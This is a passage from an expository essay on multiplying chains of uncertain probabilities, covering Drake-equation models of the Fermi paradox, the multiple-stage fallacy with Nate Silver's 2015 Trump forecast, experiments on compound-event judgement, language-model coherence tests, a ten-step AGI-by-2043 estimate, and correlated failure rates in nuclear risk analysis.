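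### Factors with a ceiling but no floor

Fodor's more general objection is to the form of the equation. Four of its factors are fractions, which cannot exceed 1 but can be arbitrarily small, so widening their ranges tends to lower the result. He points out that biologists who thought of a new chemical route to life might become more uncertain about f_l. A modeller who then widened its range would conclude that life was rarer, even though an additional route can only make it more common.

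He is right about the modeller's mistake, but multiplication doesn't cause it. Rates for alternative routes add up, so a new route should shift the distribution of λ upwards instead of stretching it in both directions. Sandberg and colleagues rely on the missing floor. An empty galaxy is astonishing only if one is confident that none of the factors is extremely small, and a ceiling of 1 doesn't justify that confidence.

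Fodor then used distributions he found more plausible. He took f_l to be log-uniform from 0.01 to 1, counted habitable moons as well as planets, and was slightly more optimistic about how many civilisations become detectable and how long they last. The median number of civilisations was nearly 10,000, with about a 6% chance of fewer than one in the Galaxy and almost no chance of fewer than one in the observable universe.

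His floor of 0.01 draws on the early appearance of life on Earth. The astronomers Charles Lineweaver and Tamara Davis had argued that if life started so quickly here, it probably starts on at least 13% of similar planets. But they began with a uniform distribution between 0 and 1, which gives all values below 1% a combined probability of only 1% before any evidence comes in. *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (2026) discusses this problem and describes an earlier analysis with a log-uniform prior, which spreads probability evenly across orders of magnitude. With that prior, the early start was only weak evidence for high rates, and fairly low ones remained quite possible, so a floor of 0.01 is a strong assumption.

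In a run more informative than his preferred one, Fodor kept the original distributions for everything except f_l, which he made log-uniform over a range from the literature. The probability that we are alone in the observable universe dropped to 0.004%, but for the Galaxy it was still 50%. Lumina's milder inputs gave lower figures for the Galaxy: 17% with f_l fixed at 16%, and 23% with a beta distribution whose mean was 9%. All of these figures are far larger than 10^−44. The claim that an empty galaxy would be unsurprising holds under much milder assumptions than the published ones, including those behind Fodor's own 6%, but the claim about an empty universe depends heavily on the extreme tail of the distribution for the origin of life.

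### Evidence from the sky and from Earth

The 52% does not account for the failure to find anyone. That failure is evidence for lower values of N, just as a safe century is evidence for a lower annual risk. Its strength depends on what astronomers would have seen if others existed. Sandberg and colleagues calculate that finding nothing at about 1,000 stars would raise the 52% only to 53%, while ruling out any civilisation within 18 parsecs (about 59 light years) would raise it to 57%. Finding no galaxy that a civilisation has visibly re-engineered would raise it to 66%. If a long-lived civilisation would usually have settled the whole Milky Way by now, the figure rises to 99.6%.

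Silence lowers the estimates of the most uncertain factors most. In their model, the early factors are the most uncertain, especially the origin of life, so silence is only weak evidence that civilisations soon destroy themselves. Verendel and Häggström (2015), in *Fermi's paradox, extraterrestrial life and the future of humanity*, had studied the same inference and found that the conclusion depends critically on the prior. Prantzos (2020), in *A probabilistic analysis of the Fermi paradox*, considers the lifetime L the most important factor in practice, because it limits how far a civilisation can spread.

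A single positive discovery would have a much larger effect than decades of silence. Lumina considered what would happen if a probe found native microbes on Saturn's moon Titan. The 48% chance of fewer than one expected civilisation in the Galaxy would fall to 6.6%, partly because moons would count as habitable, but mainly because the discovery would almost eliminate the peak near 0.

Baak and Snoek argue that humanity is already one positive observation. If the expected number of civilisations in the observable universe is n, the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−n), which is below 5% when n is below 0.051. They discard every draw below that limit. The probability of fewer than one expected civilisation then drops from 48% to 32% for the Galaxy, and from 26% to 2.4% for the observable universe.

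Many philosophers and astronomers would reject this step. Anyone who asks how often life arises must live on a planet where it did, however rare that is, so on their view our existence is no evidence of how often it happens. Baak and Snoek reply that one should judge the evidence as it would have looked beforehand, much as a run of heads is evidence against a coin being fair even after the tosses are over. They admit that the premise is open to dispute, and their floor depends on it.

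Other civilisations could also exist without being near enough to notice. With Fodor's median of 10,000 among 100 billion stars, the nearest would typically be about 800 light years away. Spahn and Teufl (2026), in *Revisiting the Fermi Paradox*, think current methods could detect a civilisation tens of light years away, and allow hundreds as a generous assumption. They calculate the chance that a signal from at least one planet within range would have reached Earth during the 65 years or so in which people could have received it. For each choice of inputs, they multiply every planet's chance of sending nothing in the right period and subtract the result from one.

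Across a wide range of inputs, the median probability of contact is below 42%. It is below 6% if life on other planets usually takes about as long to develop radio as it did on Earth. The overall probability of contact would be the mean, which could differ noticeably from these medians. Even so, the medians suggest that hearing nothing would not be surprising in a galaxy with plenty of civilisations.

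### One trial or many

An analyst who has an uncertain probability should ask how many times the model uses it. Carlsmith's chain uses each of his six probabilities once, because humanity will reach 2070 only once. A wider spread around the same means would not by itself change his 5.1%, which matters when someone applies the Drake method to AI risk. For an annual risk over a century, or a chance per star across a galaxy, the model uses the same probability p many times, so the analyst should calculate the chance of at least one event for each possible value of p, and only then take the average.

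Whether the trials share the uncertainty also matters. A hundred reactors of one design do, because whatever engineers don't know about the design applies to all of them. If the trials are instead a hundred unrelated machines, each with its own separately uncertain failure rate, the mean rate for each machine is enough.

The mean is also enough to estimate the expected number of events, even when many trials share the same uncertain probability. An insurer can multiply the number of policies by the mean probability of a claim to get the expected number of claims. But it can't reliably estimate its chance of having no claims, or far too many at once, from that number alone.

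The spread hardly matters when even the highest plausible value of p gives much less than one expected event, because the chance of at least one event is then almost exactly N × p. With an annual risk of either 0.1% or 1.9%, this holds for the first few years but not for a century. In the Drake model, the highest plausible number of expected civilisations is a trillion, so the spread matters.

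## Judging each step given the steps before it

The chain rule requires the probability of each step given the earlier ones, but people often estimate the probability of each step on its own. When steps depend on one another, these two probabilities can be far apart, and an analyst who uses the wrong one will still get a product that looks reasonable.

### How far dependence can move the answer

Suppose six events each have a 90% probability. If they are independent, the probability that all six happen is 0.9^6, or 53%. If we don't know how they depend on one another, that probability could be anywhere from 40% to 90%.

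Each event fails to happen 10% of the time. The joint probability is highest when the failures always coincide, so that all six events fail in the same 10% of cases and all six happen in the other 90%. It is lowest when the failures never coincide. Each event then takes up its own separate 10% of cases, which leaves 40% in which nothing fails. For n events with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the general rule is

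max(0, p₁ + … + pₙ − (n − 1)) ≤ P(all n) ≤ the smallest of the p's.

The chain rule holds at both the highest and lowest possible joint probabilities, but with different factors. At the highest, the first factor is 90% and the other five are 100%, because once one event has happened the rest are certain to follow. At the lowest, the factors fall with each event, from 90% for the first to 80% for the sixth.

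The bounds are much wider for middling probabilities. Six events at 50% each could have a joint probability anywhere from 0 to 50%, while independence gives 1.6%. An analyst who treats such events as independent could underestimate their joint probability by a factor of up to 32.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk and reasoning, coined the term "multiple-stage fallacy" for a way of making almost anything look improbable. Someone lists the stages that must come before an outcome, gives each a moderate probability, and multiplies the probabilities to get a small number. *Multiple stage fallacy*, an entry on the reference site Arbital, gives his reasons for distrusting the result.

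The main mistake is that people multiply unconditional probabilities when they need conditional ones. Yudkowsky thinks that even people who know to use conditional probabilities find it hard to do. Imagining that four unlikely stages have gone well changes a person's beliefs much less than seeing it happen would. Someone who had watched four surprising successes would conclude that they had misjudged the situation and raise their estimates for the remaining stages.

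He also argues that people prefer probabilities near the middle of the range. If each of six steps has a 95% chance given the ones before, the product is 74%. A cautious analyst who puts each at 80% gets 26%, and the relative gap widens with every extra step. A sceptic who wants a low answer can list more stages. Arbital adds that people who have read about overconfidence are especially prone to this error, because they have learned to be wary of numbers like 95%.

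This second argument is weaker than the first. Middling estimates make the product too low only if the true probabilities are high. If six steps each have a 20% chance and the analyst writes down 35% for each, the product is about 29 times the true value.

People also sometimes give extreme numbers. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes an experiment in which 66 people judged which of two causes of death was more common and gave odds that they were right. When they gave odds of 100 to 1, they were right only 73% of the time, and almost a quarter of their answers carried even longer odds. An analyst who gives odds of 100 to 1 on each of six steps will get a product of 94%, when it should be 15% if the right figure for each step is 73%.

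Yudkowsky's remaining objection is that other routes to the outcome may skip some of the listed stages. A chain gives the probability of reaching the outcome by one route, so the analyst has to add the probability of the others. He concluded that the method was "doomed" and that nobody should use it.

### Nate Silver's six stages

His main example was a forecast by Nate Silver, the statistician who edited the news site FiveThirtyEight. In August 2015 Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. He listed six stages that Trump would have to survive: "Free-for-all", "Heightened scrutiny", "Iowa and New Hampshire", "Winnowing", "Delegate accumulation" and "Endgame". He gave Trump at most a 50% chance of surviving each, and 0.5^6 is about 1.6%.

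By late March 2016 Trump had passed four stages, and prediction markets gave him a 75% chance of the nomination, while Silver's numbers implied 25%. Yudkowsky objected mainly to the claim that a candidate who had already survived four stages would still have only an even chance at each of the last two. The market price implied roughly 80% for winning enough delegates and 90% for getting through the convention after that. Yudkowsky had little objection to the low starting figure, since Trump's success surprised many people.

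Trump's survival through the early stages revealed his strength and also directly raised his chances in the later ones. Sam Wang, who wrote about the election on a Princeton University site, pointed out in *Did data journalism lose* that the Republican nomination rules gave Trump an advantage once he had lasted until January.

Correcting only the last two stages still leaves the forecast too low. With 50% for each of the first four and 75% for the last two together, the product is 4.7%. Silver wrote in a May 2016 review, quoted in *We didn’t just get unlucky* (2016), that 2% or 5% had been too low but 10% or 15% would have been reasonable. To reach 10–15% with the last two stages corrected, he would also have needed 60–67% for each of the first four. By that standard, the last two stages account for only about half of the error, measured as a ratio. The early stages may have depended on one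 another too, or he may have underrated Trump from the start.

The comparison with the market is also a little unfair to Silver. By late March, traders knew that Trump had passed four stages, and they also knew how many delegates he had and which rivals were left. In August 2015, the right conditional probability was an average over all the ways he might have got that far, including narrowly. It could have been well below 75% and still above 25%.

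Silver soon departed from his formula. According to Morris (2016), he gave Trump a 12% or 13% chance in early January, before Iowa and New Hampshire had voted, when the six stages would have implied 6% at most. Business Insider's *NATE SILVER* reported that he later admitted the early odds had not come from a statistical model, and Wang (2016), in *Nate Silver mostly puts his finger on what happened*, agreed that this was a mistake. The forecast illustrates Yudkowsky's argument well, but it was a quick judgement about one election, and one surprising winner can't show that chains generally give answers that are too low.

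Trump won enough delegates in the fifth stage to avoid a convention fight in the sixth. Arbital counts this as a route that Silver overlooked. It could just as well mean that the conditional probability for the sixth stage should have been close to 1, since a candidate with a majority of the delegates has nearly secured the nomination.

### When a chain is sound

Yudkowsky's other example was a calculation by the blogger Jeff Kaufman about cryonics, the practice of freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them later. Yudkowsky called it "absolutely ridiculous and egregious". Kaufman replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) that his probabilities were already conditional. For instance, his probability that his cryonics organisation would go out of business assumed that society had not already collapsed.

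He had also tried to imagine what success at the earlier steps would mean for the later ones. He thought simulating a frozen person's brain was unlikely to be too expensive, because a society that had got that far would probably have very cheap computers. He put the chance of reviving the body directly at under 0.1%. He denied being a motivated sceptic, since he had wanted cryonics to work and, before building the model, had chosen the probability at which he would sign up.

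Kaufman conceded that it is hard to judge a step while imagining that several earlier steps have succeeded, and he considered this a reason to give such forecasts less weight. He also conceded that an early version of his model included so many "other" categories that they alone gave a 75% chance of failure.

Kaufman's best argument for the method was the conversion funnel. To predict how many people will complete a process, businesses estimate what share of people get from each step to the next and multiply the shares. He reports that this does much better than guessing the overall rate. But businesses can observe people at each step, and most forecasts of catastrophe lack such data. If 30% of the customers who reach a checkout page go on to pay, that figure is already conditional, because it comes from people who got that far. The success of funnels is good evidence for multiplying conditional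 probabilities, but it doesn't show that people can estimate them well when nobody has yet reached the later steps.

A chain of probabilities is well supported when the outcome requires every step and someone has observed what happens after the earlier ones. Without such observations, the analyst can at least work out what probability her numbers imply after each success. With Silver's numbers, Trump's chances would be 3% after one success, then 6%, 12.5%, 25% and 50%. An analyst who would not accept 25% for a candidate who had won early primaries and outlasted most of his rivals should change the factors before the voting starts.

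People can make the opposite mistake when they argue that an outcome could come about in many ways. Suppose there are ten routes to a disaster and each has a 10% chance on its own. If they are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9^10, or 65%. But the chance that all ten fail is also a product of conditional probabilities. If nine routes have failed, whatever blocked them may well block the tenth. If the first route has a 10% chance and each later one has only a 5% chance given the earlier failures, the chance that at least one succeeds falls to 43%.

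Avoiding extreme probabilities also causes errors when an outcome can happen by several routes. Twenty independent routes with a 1% chance each give a total of 18%. Someone who feels that 1% is too extreme and writes 5% for each gets 64%. Listing routes can therefore make almost anything look likely, which is the opposite of the effect that listing stages can have.

### Experiments on compound events

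Psychologists have found that people who judge a whole series of events at a glance tend to overestimate the chance that all of them will happen, which is the reverse of the error that worried Yudkowsky. In *On the subjective probability of compound events* (1973), Maya Bar-Hillel asked people to choose between bets. One paid out if a single marble drawn from a bag of half red and half white marbles was red, a 50% chance. Another required drawing seven red marbles in a row from a bag that was 90% red, with each marble replaced before the next draw. The chance of that is 0.9^7, or 48%, but most people preferred it.

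They also preferred the 50% bet to a bet that at least one of seven draws from a bag that was 10% red would be red, which had a 52% chance of winning. So people overestimated the "and" event and underestimated the "or" event. A common explanation is that they start from the probability of a single draw, 90% or 10%, and don't adjust it enough.

Multiplying the probabilities corrects this mistake. The bettors knew the probability of each draw, and the draws were independent, so they could only go wrong in combining the numbers. Yudkowsky's complaint is about the numbers being multiplied, and a person can easily make both errors. Someone might feel that a six-step plan is bound to succeed, then calculate a product that is far too low because she used unconditional probabilities.

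Experience with the separate events may not help much. Nilsson, Rieskamp and Jenny (2013) found in *Exploring the Overestimation of Conjunctive Probabilities* that with more experience, people's estimates for combinations tracked the true values more closely but were still too high.

The bias for "or" events is less consistent. Yousif and Keil (2020), in *Illusory causal connections and their effect on subjective probability*, asked people to imagine 20 draws, with replacement, from a jar with one red marble and 19 blue ones. The chance of drawing the red marble at least once is 64%. When the alternative was a simple bet with a 60% chance of winning, 74 of 100 people chose the simple bet. When the simple bet was better, with a 70% chance, 72 of another 100 chose it, so the odds seem to have made almost no difference.

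Yousif and Keil then asked other groups to estimate such probabilities directly. The average answers were between 38% and 42%, but the right answer was about 63%. When they instead described a button with a 1 in 100 chance of a prize and asked about pressing it 100 times, people overestimated the chance of winning, even though the mathematics is the same as for a jar of 100 marbles. Beyth-Marom (1981), in *The Subjective Probability of Conjunctions*, had likewise concluded that people use different strategies for "and" events in different situations. An analyst therefore can't correct for the bias by moving every intuitive estimate in the same direction.

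### What people leave out

The task in *Fault Trees* (1978) is closer to what an analyst does when building a model. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein gave people a diagram of reasons why a car might not start. The full tree had branches for the battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine and mischief, plus one for all other problems. People estimated how many of every 100 starting failures each branch would account for.

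Some people saw a version of the diagram with three of the named branches missing. The instructions told them that the diagram probably didn't cover everything. They moved only a small part of the missing branches' share to "other", though they would have moved all of it if they had noticed what was missing.

| Group | Branches missing | Share given to "other" | Share with full adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
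| 93 students | None | 7.8% | |
| 29 students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| 26 students | Battery, fuel, engine | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| 13 mechanics | None | 6.0% | |
| 16 mechanics | Starting, ignition, mischief | 21.5% | 44.1% |

The mechanics averaged about 15 years of experience. Slovic and colleagues describe them as almost as insensitive to the missing branches as the students, which seems slightly harsh, because the mechanics moved about 40% of the way to the right answer, while students with the same diagram moved 16% of the way. The groups of mechanics were small, but a later study, *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, also found that people who knew more about the subject were less biased, though they still didn't adjust fully.

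An incomplete list can make the estimate for a chain too high or too low, depending on what is being listed. An analyst who judges a step by listing ways it could fail will probably miss some and put the step's probability too high. If she instead lists routes to a disaster and misses some, she will put the disaster's probability too low. In a second experiment, people who saw an incomplete tree also gave lower estimates of how often cars fail to start.

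Fischhoff and colleagues also found that people gave a problem more weight when the tree showed it as two branches instead of one. This supports Yudkowsky's suspicion of long lists of stages. If an analyst splits one obstacle into two, people may give the two parts a larger combined chance of stopping the process than they would have given the whole. Adding more detail to the tree, however, had only small effects.

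### Tests with language models

Researchers have recently begun asking language models similar questions. The simplest test is whether a model ever rates "A and B" as more probable than A alone, which it cannot be. *OptimismBench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini Flash 3 never made this error on its English questions, while Claude Haiku 4.5 made it in 5% of cases and Mistral Large in 10%.

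A model can rank A above "A and B" and still estimate both poorly, so passing that test is only weak evidence of accuracy. The same five models did much worse when the researchers made a factor in the question stronger, moving their estimates in the wrong direction in 28–33% of cases. This failure matters more than the earlier success because a chain needs estimates that respond correctly to changed conditions.

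Good performance can also depend on the wording. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) tested a model called Jev on a well-known type of puzzle, which asks whether a person is more likely to have a certain job or to have that job and belong to an activist group. Jev answered correctly in all 500 trials with the original wording and incorrectly in all 500 with an edited version. It may have learned the answer to a famous puzzle without learning the rule behind it.

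A stricter test, based on the law of total probability, compares a model's direct estimate for an event with the weighted average of its estimates under each possible condition. *Latent Coherence* (2026) applied this test to seven leading models and found that the most coherent was about 4.5 times as coherent as the least. Persistent mismatches didn't depend on how long a model reasoned, but they tended to indicate wrong answers. A human forecaster could likewise compare her direct estimate with the one she gets from a chain. If the two differ, at least one is wrong, though the comparison doesn't show which.

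*Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025) includes a prompt that instructs a model to estimate the probability of each key event and combine the probabilities, "considering how probabilities compound". The prompt says to analyse each event "individually" and never mentions the earlier events, which invites the error that Yudkowsky described.

*Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) describes a different approach, in which one AI agent splits a question into up to five subquestions and other agents forecast those without knowing the main question. The first agent then forecasts the main question using their answers as additional evidence, without being required to multiply them. This avoids mechanically multiplying unconditional probabilities, but the final forecast is again a direct judgement of the whole, the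 kind of judgement Bar-Hillel's bettors got wrong.

### Ten steps to transformative AGI by 2043

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, built a longer chain than Carlsmith's or Silver's and defended it in advance against the charge that it committed the multiple-stage fallacy. Ari Allyn-Feuer worked on AI at the drug company GSK, and Ted Sanders was a research engineer at OpenAI. They entered the paper in a contest run by Open Philanthropy, whose judges put the probability of artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2043 at between about 10% and 45%. The contest defined AGI as AI that people can quickly and affordably train to do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders took this to mean systems already in use on a large scale.

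| By 2043 | Probability, given the steps above | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. People invent the algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| 2. AGIs can learn faster than humans | 40% | 24% |
| 3. Running one costs under $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% | 3.8% |
| 4. Cheap, capable robots exist at scale | 60% | 2.3% |
| 5. Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% | 1.1% |
| 6. Human regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% | 0.74% |
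| 7. AI itself doesn't cause a delay | 90% | 0.67% |
| 8. Wars don't derail progress | 70% | 0.47% |
| 9. Pandemics don't derail progress | 90% | 0.42% |
| 10. Severe depressions don't derail progress | 95% | 0.40% |

They admitted that any framework with ten factors is "almost fated to produce low odds". The geometric mean of the factors would have to be 79% for the product to reach 10%, and 92% for it to reach 45%, the judges' upper figure. A reader who avoids probabilities above 90% therefore can't reach the top of the judges' range, whatever the evidence about AI.

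They replied to the criticism that they had used unconditional probabilities by saying that several of their conditional estimates differ a lot from their unconditional ones. They assumed that a world on its way to transformative AGI would build chip factories and power plants much faster than today's world does. They also assumed that it would face more regulation and a higher risk of war, because governments would see AGI coming. Conditioning lowers the probability of avoiding delays from regulation and war, so treating those steps as independent would have made the product too high.

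The fifth step is harder to assess. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders were very unsure how much computing AGI would need, giving a 20% chance that it was more than 10,000 times above or below what the human brain uses. If AGI needs little computing, it is more likely to be cheap, and the world also needs fewer chips. So if the third step succeeds, the fifth should be much more likely to succeed too. They raised their estimate for the fifth step to 46%, but that might still be too low. Even if it were 100%, the final probability would be only 0.9%.

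Better conditioning on the later steps alone could not bring the estimate near the judges' figures either, because the first three factors multiply to 3.8% and no later factor can raise that. Someone who thinks the answer should be 10% or more has to dispute the estimates for algorithms, learning or the cost of computing, whatever they think of multiplying long chains of probabilities.

The criticism of splitting applies more strongly to the last five factors. Together they imply a 62% chance that something derails progress. The experiment with split branches suggests that someone asked for that probability in a single question might give a lower figure. Removing all five factors would raise the final answer to 1.1%.

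Allyn-Feuer and Sanders defended against the charge of overlooking other routes by keeping most of their steps general. For example, they didn't assume any particular algorithm. Their main specific assumption was that AGI would run on ordinary semiconductor chips from expensive factories, which they thought almost certain by 2043. Their fourth step is also a strong requirement, but it follows from a definition that includes nearly all valuable work, much of it physical.

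The deadline is more than 16 years away, so none of the ten steps has a final result. The two software estimates are the most out of date, because Allyn-Feuer and Sanders made them within months of ChatGPT's release and AI has improved a great deal since. If both of those steps were certain and nothing else changed, the overall probability would rise from 0.4% to 1.7%. If the third step were certain too, it would be 10%. But rapid success in the early steps would be a reason to reconsider the other seven estimates, because they were made before anyone had seen that success.

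## When the factors are uncertain together

An analyst who has misjudged one factor in a chain may have misjudged others for the same reason. For example, if progress in AI is easier than Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought, their estimates for algorithms and for learning speed are probably both too low. Uncertainty is shared when learning that one factor's probability is higher than thought would change the estimate of another's. Shared uncertainty makes the mean of a product differ from the product of the means, even when every mean is right.

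In the two-value chain, the analyst tossed a separate coin for each of the six factors. Suppose she now tosses a single coin and sets all six factors to 0.9 on heads or 0.1 on tails. Each factor's mean is still 0.5. But the product is 53% half the time and one in a million the other half, so its mean is 26.6%, which is 17 times the 1.56% she got from separate coins.

### Shared uncertainty and event dependence

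Correctly modeling how one step affects another doesn't solve this problem. Suppose two identical pumps are in separate buildings, and the failure of one has no effect on the other. There is no event dependence, so for any given failure probability p, the chance that both fail is p². If engineers are unsure of p, the chance that both fail is the mean of p², which is higher than the square of the mean. Squaring their best estimate of p therefore gives an answer that is too low, even though neither pump affects the other.

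The chain rule still holds, but an analyst who uses it with single numbers has to treat each success as evidence about the unknown probabilities. With the single coin, the first step has a 50% chance. If it succeeds, there is a 90% chance that the coin landed heads, so the second step has an 82% chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). The third has an 89% chance, and the rest have about 90% each. The product of the six probabilities is 26.6%. Yudkowsky's argument about surprising successes requires the same sort of revision.

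An analyst can therefore get the right mean either by revising her point estimates after each imagined success or by drawing jointly from the original distributions in a simulation, which also gives the spread of the results. Doing both would count the shared uncertainty twice.

### The covariance formula

The covariance of two quantities is the average of the product of their distances from their means:

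cov(X, Y) = E[(X − E[X]) × (Y − E[Y])].

Multiplying out the brackets gives E[X × Y] − E[X] × E[Y], so

E[X × Y] = E[X] × E[Y] + cov(X, Y).

The covariance is positive if X and Y tend to be above their means together. If one coin flip sets two factors of the two-value chain, both are 0.9 or both are 0.1. Each is then 0.4 from its mean of 0.5, in the same direction, so the covariance is 0.16 and the mean product is 0.25 + 0.16 = 0.41. If one factor were always 0.9 when the other was 0.1, the covariance would be −0.16 and the product would always be 0.09. Multiplying the means can therefore overestimate the mean product as well as underestimate it.

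The correlation ρ is the covariance divided by both standard deviations, which puts it on a scale from −1 to 1. If c is each factor's standard deviation divided by its mean, the formula becomes

E[X × Y] = E[X] × E[Y] × (1 + ρ × c_X × c_Y).

Correlation between two factors therefore matters much more when both are wide.

Factors rarely share all their uncertainty. Suppose an unanswered question, such as whether a technology is easier to build than experts think, has two equally likely answers. If the answer is favourable, each factor has a 75% chance of being 0.9 and otherwise is 0.1. If it is unfavourable, these chances are reversed. The factors then average 0.7 in the favourable case and 0.3 in the unfavourable one, and the mean product of the six factors is (0.7^6 + 0.3^6)/2, or 5.9%.

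| Chance that a factor matches the hidden answer | Correlation between any two factors | Mean product |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 1.6% |
| 60% | 0.04 | 2.2% |
| 75% | 0.25 | 5.9% |
| 90% | 0.64 | 15.2% |
| 100% | 1 | 26.6% |

A correlation of only 0.25 nearly quadruples the mean. Six factors form 15 pairs, and every pair contributes.

Correlations between pairs of factors don't fully determine the mean. If the analyst uses one coin for all six factors half the time and separate coins the other half, any two factors have a correlation of 0.5 and the mean is 14.1%. If a hidden question produces the same correlation, the mean is 11.5%.

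### Identical parts in a reactor

Apostolakis and Kaplan described the problem to reactor analysts in their 1981 paper "Pitfalls in Risk Calculations". Engineers estimate the failure rate of one pump from records of many similar pumps, so if the estimate is too low for one, it is too low for all of them. Analysts call this the state-of-knowledge correlation. In a simulation, they can correct for it by drawing the failure rate once per run and using that value for every part whose estimate comes from the same data.

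Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues (2017), in *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking*, work through an example for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Two motor-operated valves are in parallel, and the system fails only if both fail to open. If both have the same uncertain failure probability X, the probability of system failure is X², and

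E[X²] = E[X]² + Var(X),

because the covariance of a quantity with itself is its variance. Using data from the 1981 paper, they take a mean of 1.5 in 1,000 for X and a mean of 6 in a million for X². Squaring the mean of X gives only 2.25 in a million, which is too low by a factor of 2.7. The variance of the result is too low by a factor of 50.6, so its standard deviation is about seven times too small.

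For a lognormal X, the mean of X^n is exp(nμ + n²σ²/2), while the nth power of X's mean is exp(nμ + nσ²/2). So when n factors all equal X, the mean of their product is exp(n(n − 1)σ²/2) times the product of their means. This ratio is exp(σ²) for two factors and exp(3σ²) for three.

| Error factor (95th percentile ÷ median) | True mean ÷ product of means, two parts | Three parts |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.6 | 3.8 |
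| 5 | 2.6 | 18 |
| 10 | 7.1 | 357 |
| 50 | 286 | 23 million |

The ratios grow so fast because the mean of X² or X³ comes mostly from rare draws with a very high failure rate, and in those draws all the parts have that high rate at once. Collier and Reistle's AND gate with a shared draw is the two-part case with an error factor of 5.

*A Sensitivity Analysis of Interfacing Systems LOCA Frequency* (Kim, Park and Jang, 2014) gives an extreme example from South Korea's standard reactors. It examines an accident in which high-pressure reactor coolant breaks into a system built for low pressure. On each of the two most likely routes, two identical valves in series rupture and a relief valve fails to open. The existing safety assessments treated the two rupture rates as separately uncertain and gave a mean of 1.8 accidents per billion years. With a single shared rate, the mean rose to 506 per billion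 years, 286 times as high. The increase is this large because the assessments had assumed an error factor of 50 for these valves, as the table shows.

The increase depends heavily on the shape of the distribution. Kim and colleagues repeated the calculation with newer American data, in which the rupture rate follows a gamma distribution, another common choice for positive quantities. For two identical parts, a gamma distribution with shape parameter α multiplies the mean by 1 + 1/α, which is 4.3 for their α of 0.3. That gamma distribution has an error factor of 18.8, and a lognormal with the same error factor would have multiplied the mean by 24. Two distributions with the same median and 95th percentile can thus give increases that differ by a factor of more than five, because their tails differ beyond that percentile.

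Shared uncertainty also widened the disagreement between the data sources. The older data gave an accident frequency about 1,400 times as high as the newer data without shared uncertainty, and about 92,000 times as high with it. An analyst who corrects for shared uncertainty but doesn't examine her widest distributions may therefore replace an answer that is much too low with one that is much too high.

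In its 2018 guide for proposed changes to power plants, the NRC tells analysts to correlate the draws for parts that share a parameter. They can skip this if they show that the correlation doesn't matter to the decision, for example because most of the risk comes from accidents that don't involve several events with the same parameter. Drouin and colleagues point out that showing this can take as much work as including the correlation.

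Drouin and colleagues also warn about discarding rare combinations of failures. A reactor model can contain a huge number of combinations, so analysts usually discard those below some frequency, such as once per billion years. If the software ignores shared uncertainty when it calculates the frequencies, it may discard combinations that belong in the model. For example, the failure of two identical parts, each with an error factor of 10, might appear to have a frequency of 0.5 per billion years and be discarded, when its true mean is 3.5 per billion years. They expect the problem to be more serious for future reactors, because those reactors have lower calculated risks.

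### Common-cause failure

Two parts can also fail together because one event disables both. A flood may reach both pumps, or a technician may make the same mistake on each. Reactor analysts call this common-cause failure, and it is a form of event dependence. It would remain even if engineers knew every failure rate exactly, whereas shared uncertainty about the rates would disappear. Shared uncertainty also affects pumps that no single event could disable together.

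A model needs to account for both common-cause failures and shared failure rates, which apply to different groups of parts. In an example from Drouin and colleagues, the common-cause group contains the pumps of one system, while the group with a shared failure rate contains every pump of that type in the plant.

For a pair of pumps, common causes can matter far more than shared uncertainty. Deng calculates that the mean chance of two motor-driven pumps both failing in a 24-hour run is 1.9 in 100 million if their failure rates are separately uncertain, and 5.8 in 100 million if they share one uncertain rate. The chance that a common cause disables both is 930 in 100 million, about 160 times the shared-rate figure. This implies that roughly one in fifteen failures of a pump also involves the other pump. A model that included the shared uncertainty but left out common causes would miss almost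 all the risk of losing both pumps.

With each extra pump, shared uncertainty raises the true mean above the product of the means by a larger factor. For three pumps, Deng's true mean is 15 times that product. The effect is smaller for emergency diesel generators because engineers know their failure rate more precisely. The true mean for two generators with a shared rate is about 1.5 times the product of their means.

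### Drawing correlated factors

Using the same draw for several factors makes them perfectly correlated. To make them partly correlated, an analyst can build each factor from a common variable and a separate one. For lognormal factors she might calculate

ln X_i = μ_i + σ_i × (√ρ × Z + √(1 − ρ) × Z_i),

where Z and the Z_i are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Every factor uses the same Z, but each has its own Z_i. The logarithms of any two factors then have a correlation of ρ. For two factors of equal spread, the mean product is exp(ρσ²) times the product of the means. With an error factor of 10, a correlation of 0.5 raises the mean by a factor of 2.7, compared with 7.1 for full correlation.

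Earthquake engineers use a version of this called the Reed–McCann procedure. *Evaluation of Correlated Failure Effects on Seismic Fragility Analysis* (Korlapati, Mehta and Isbiliroglu, 2026) illustrates it with two identical tanks standing near each other. The uncertainty about how strong an earthquake each tank can withstand has a logarithmic standard deviation of 0.30. The tanks are made of the same material, fail in the same way and were analyzed by the same method, so an error in the estimate for one would partly apply to the other. The example assigns a standard deviation of 0.15 to this shared part. Variances add, which leaves √(0.30² − 0.15²) = 0.26 for the separate part. The shared part is a quarter of the total variance, so the correlation is 0.25.

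This method has the advantage of making the analyst name what the factors have in common. A stated source such as "same soil" or "same calculation" gives others something to dispute, which a bare correlation of 0.25 doesn't. But the analyst still sets the sizes of the shared parts largely by judgement. For example, when components had different standard deviations for the same source of error, Korlapati and colleagues used the smaller one as the shared part.

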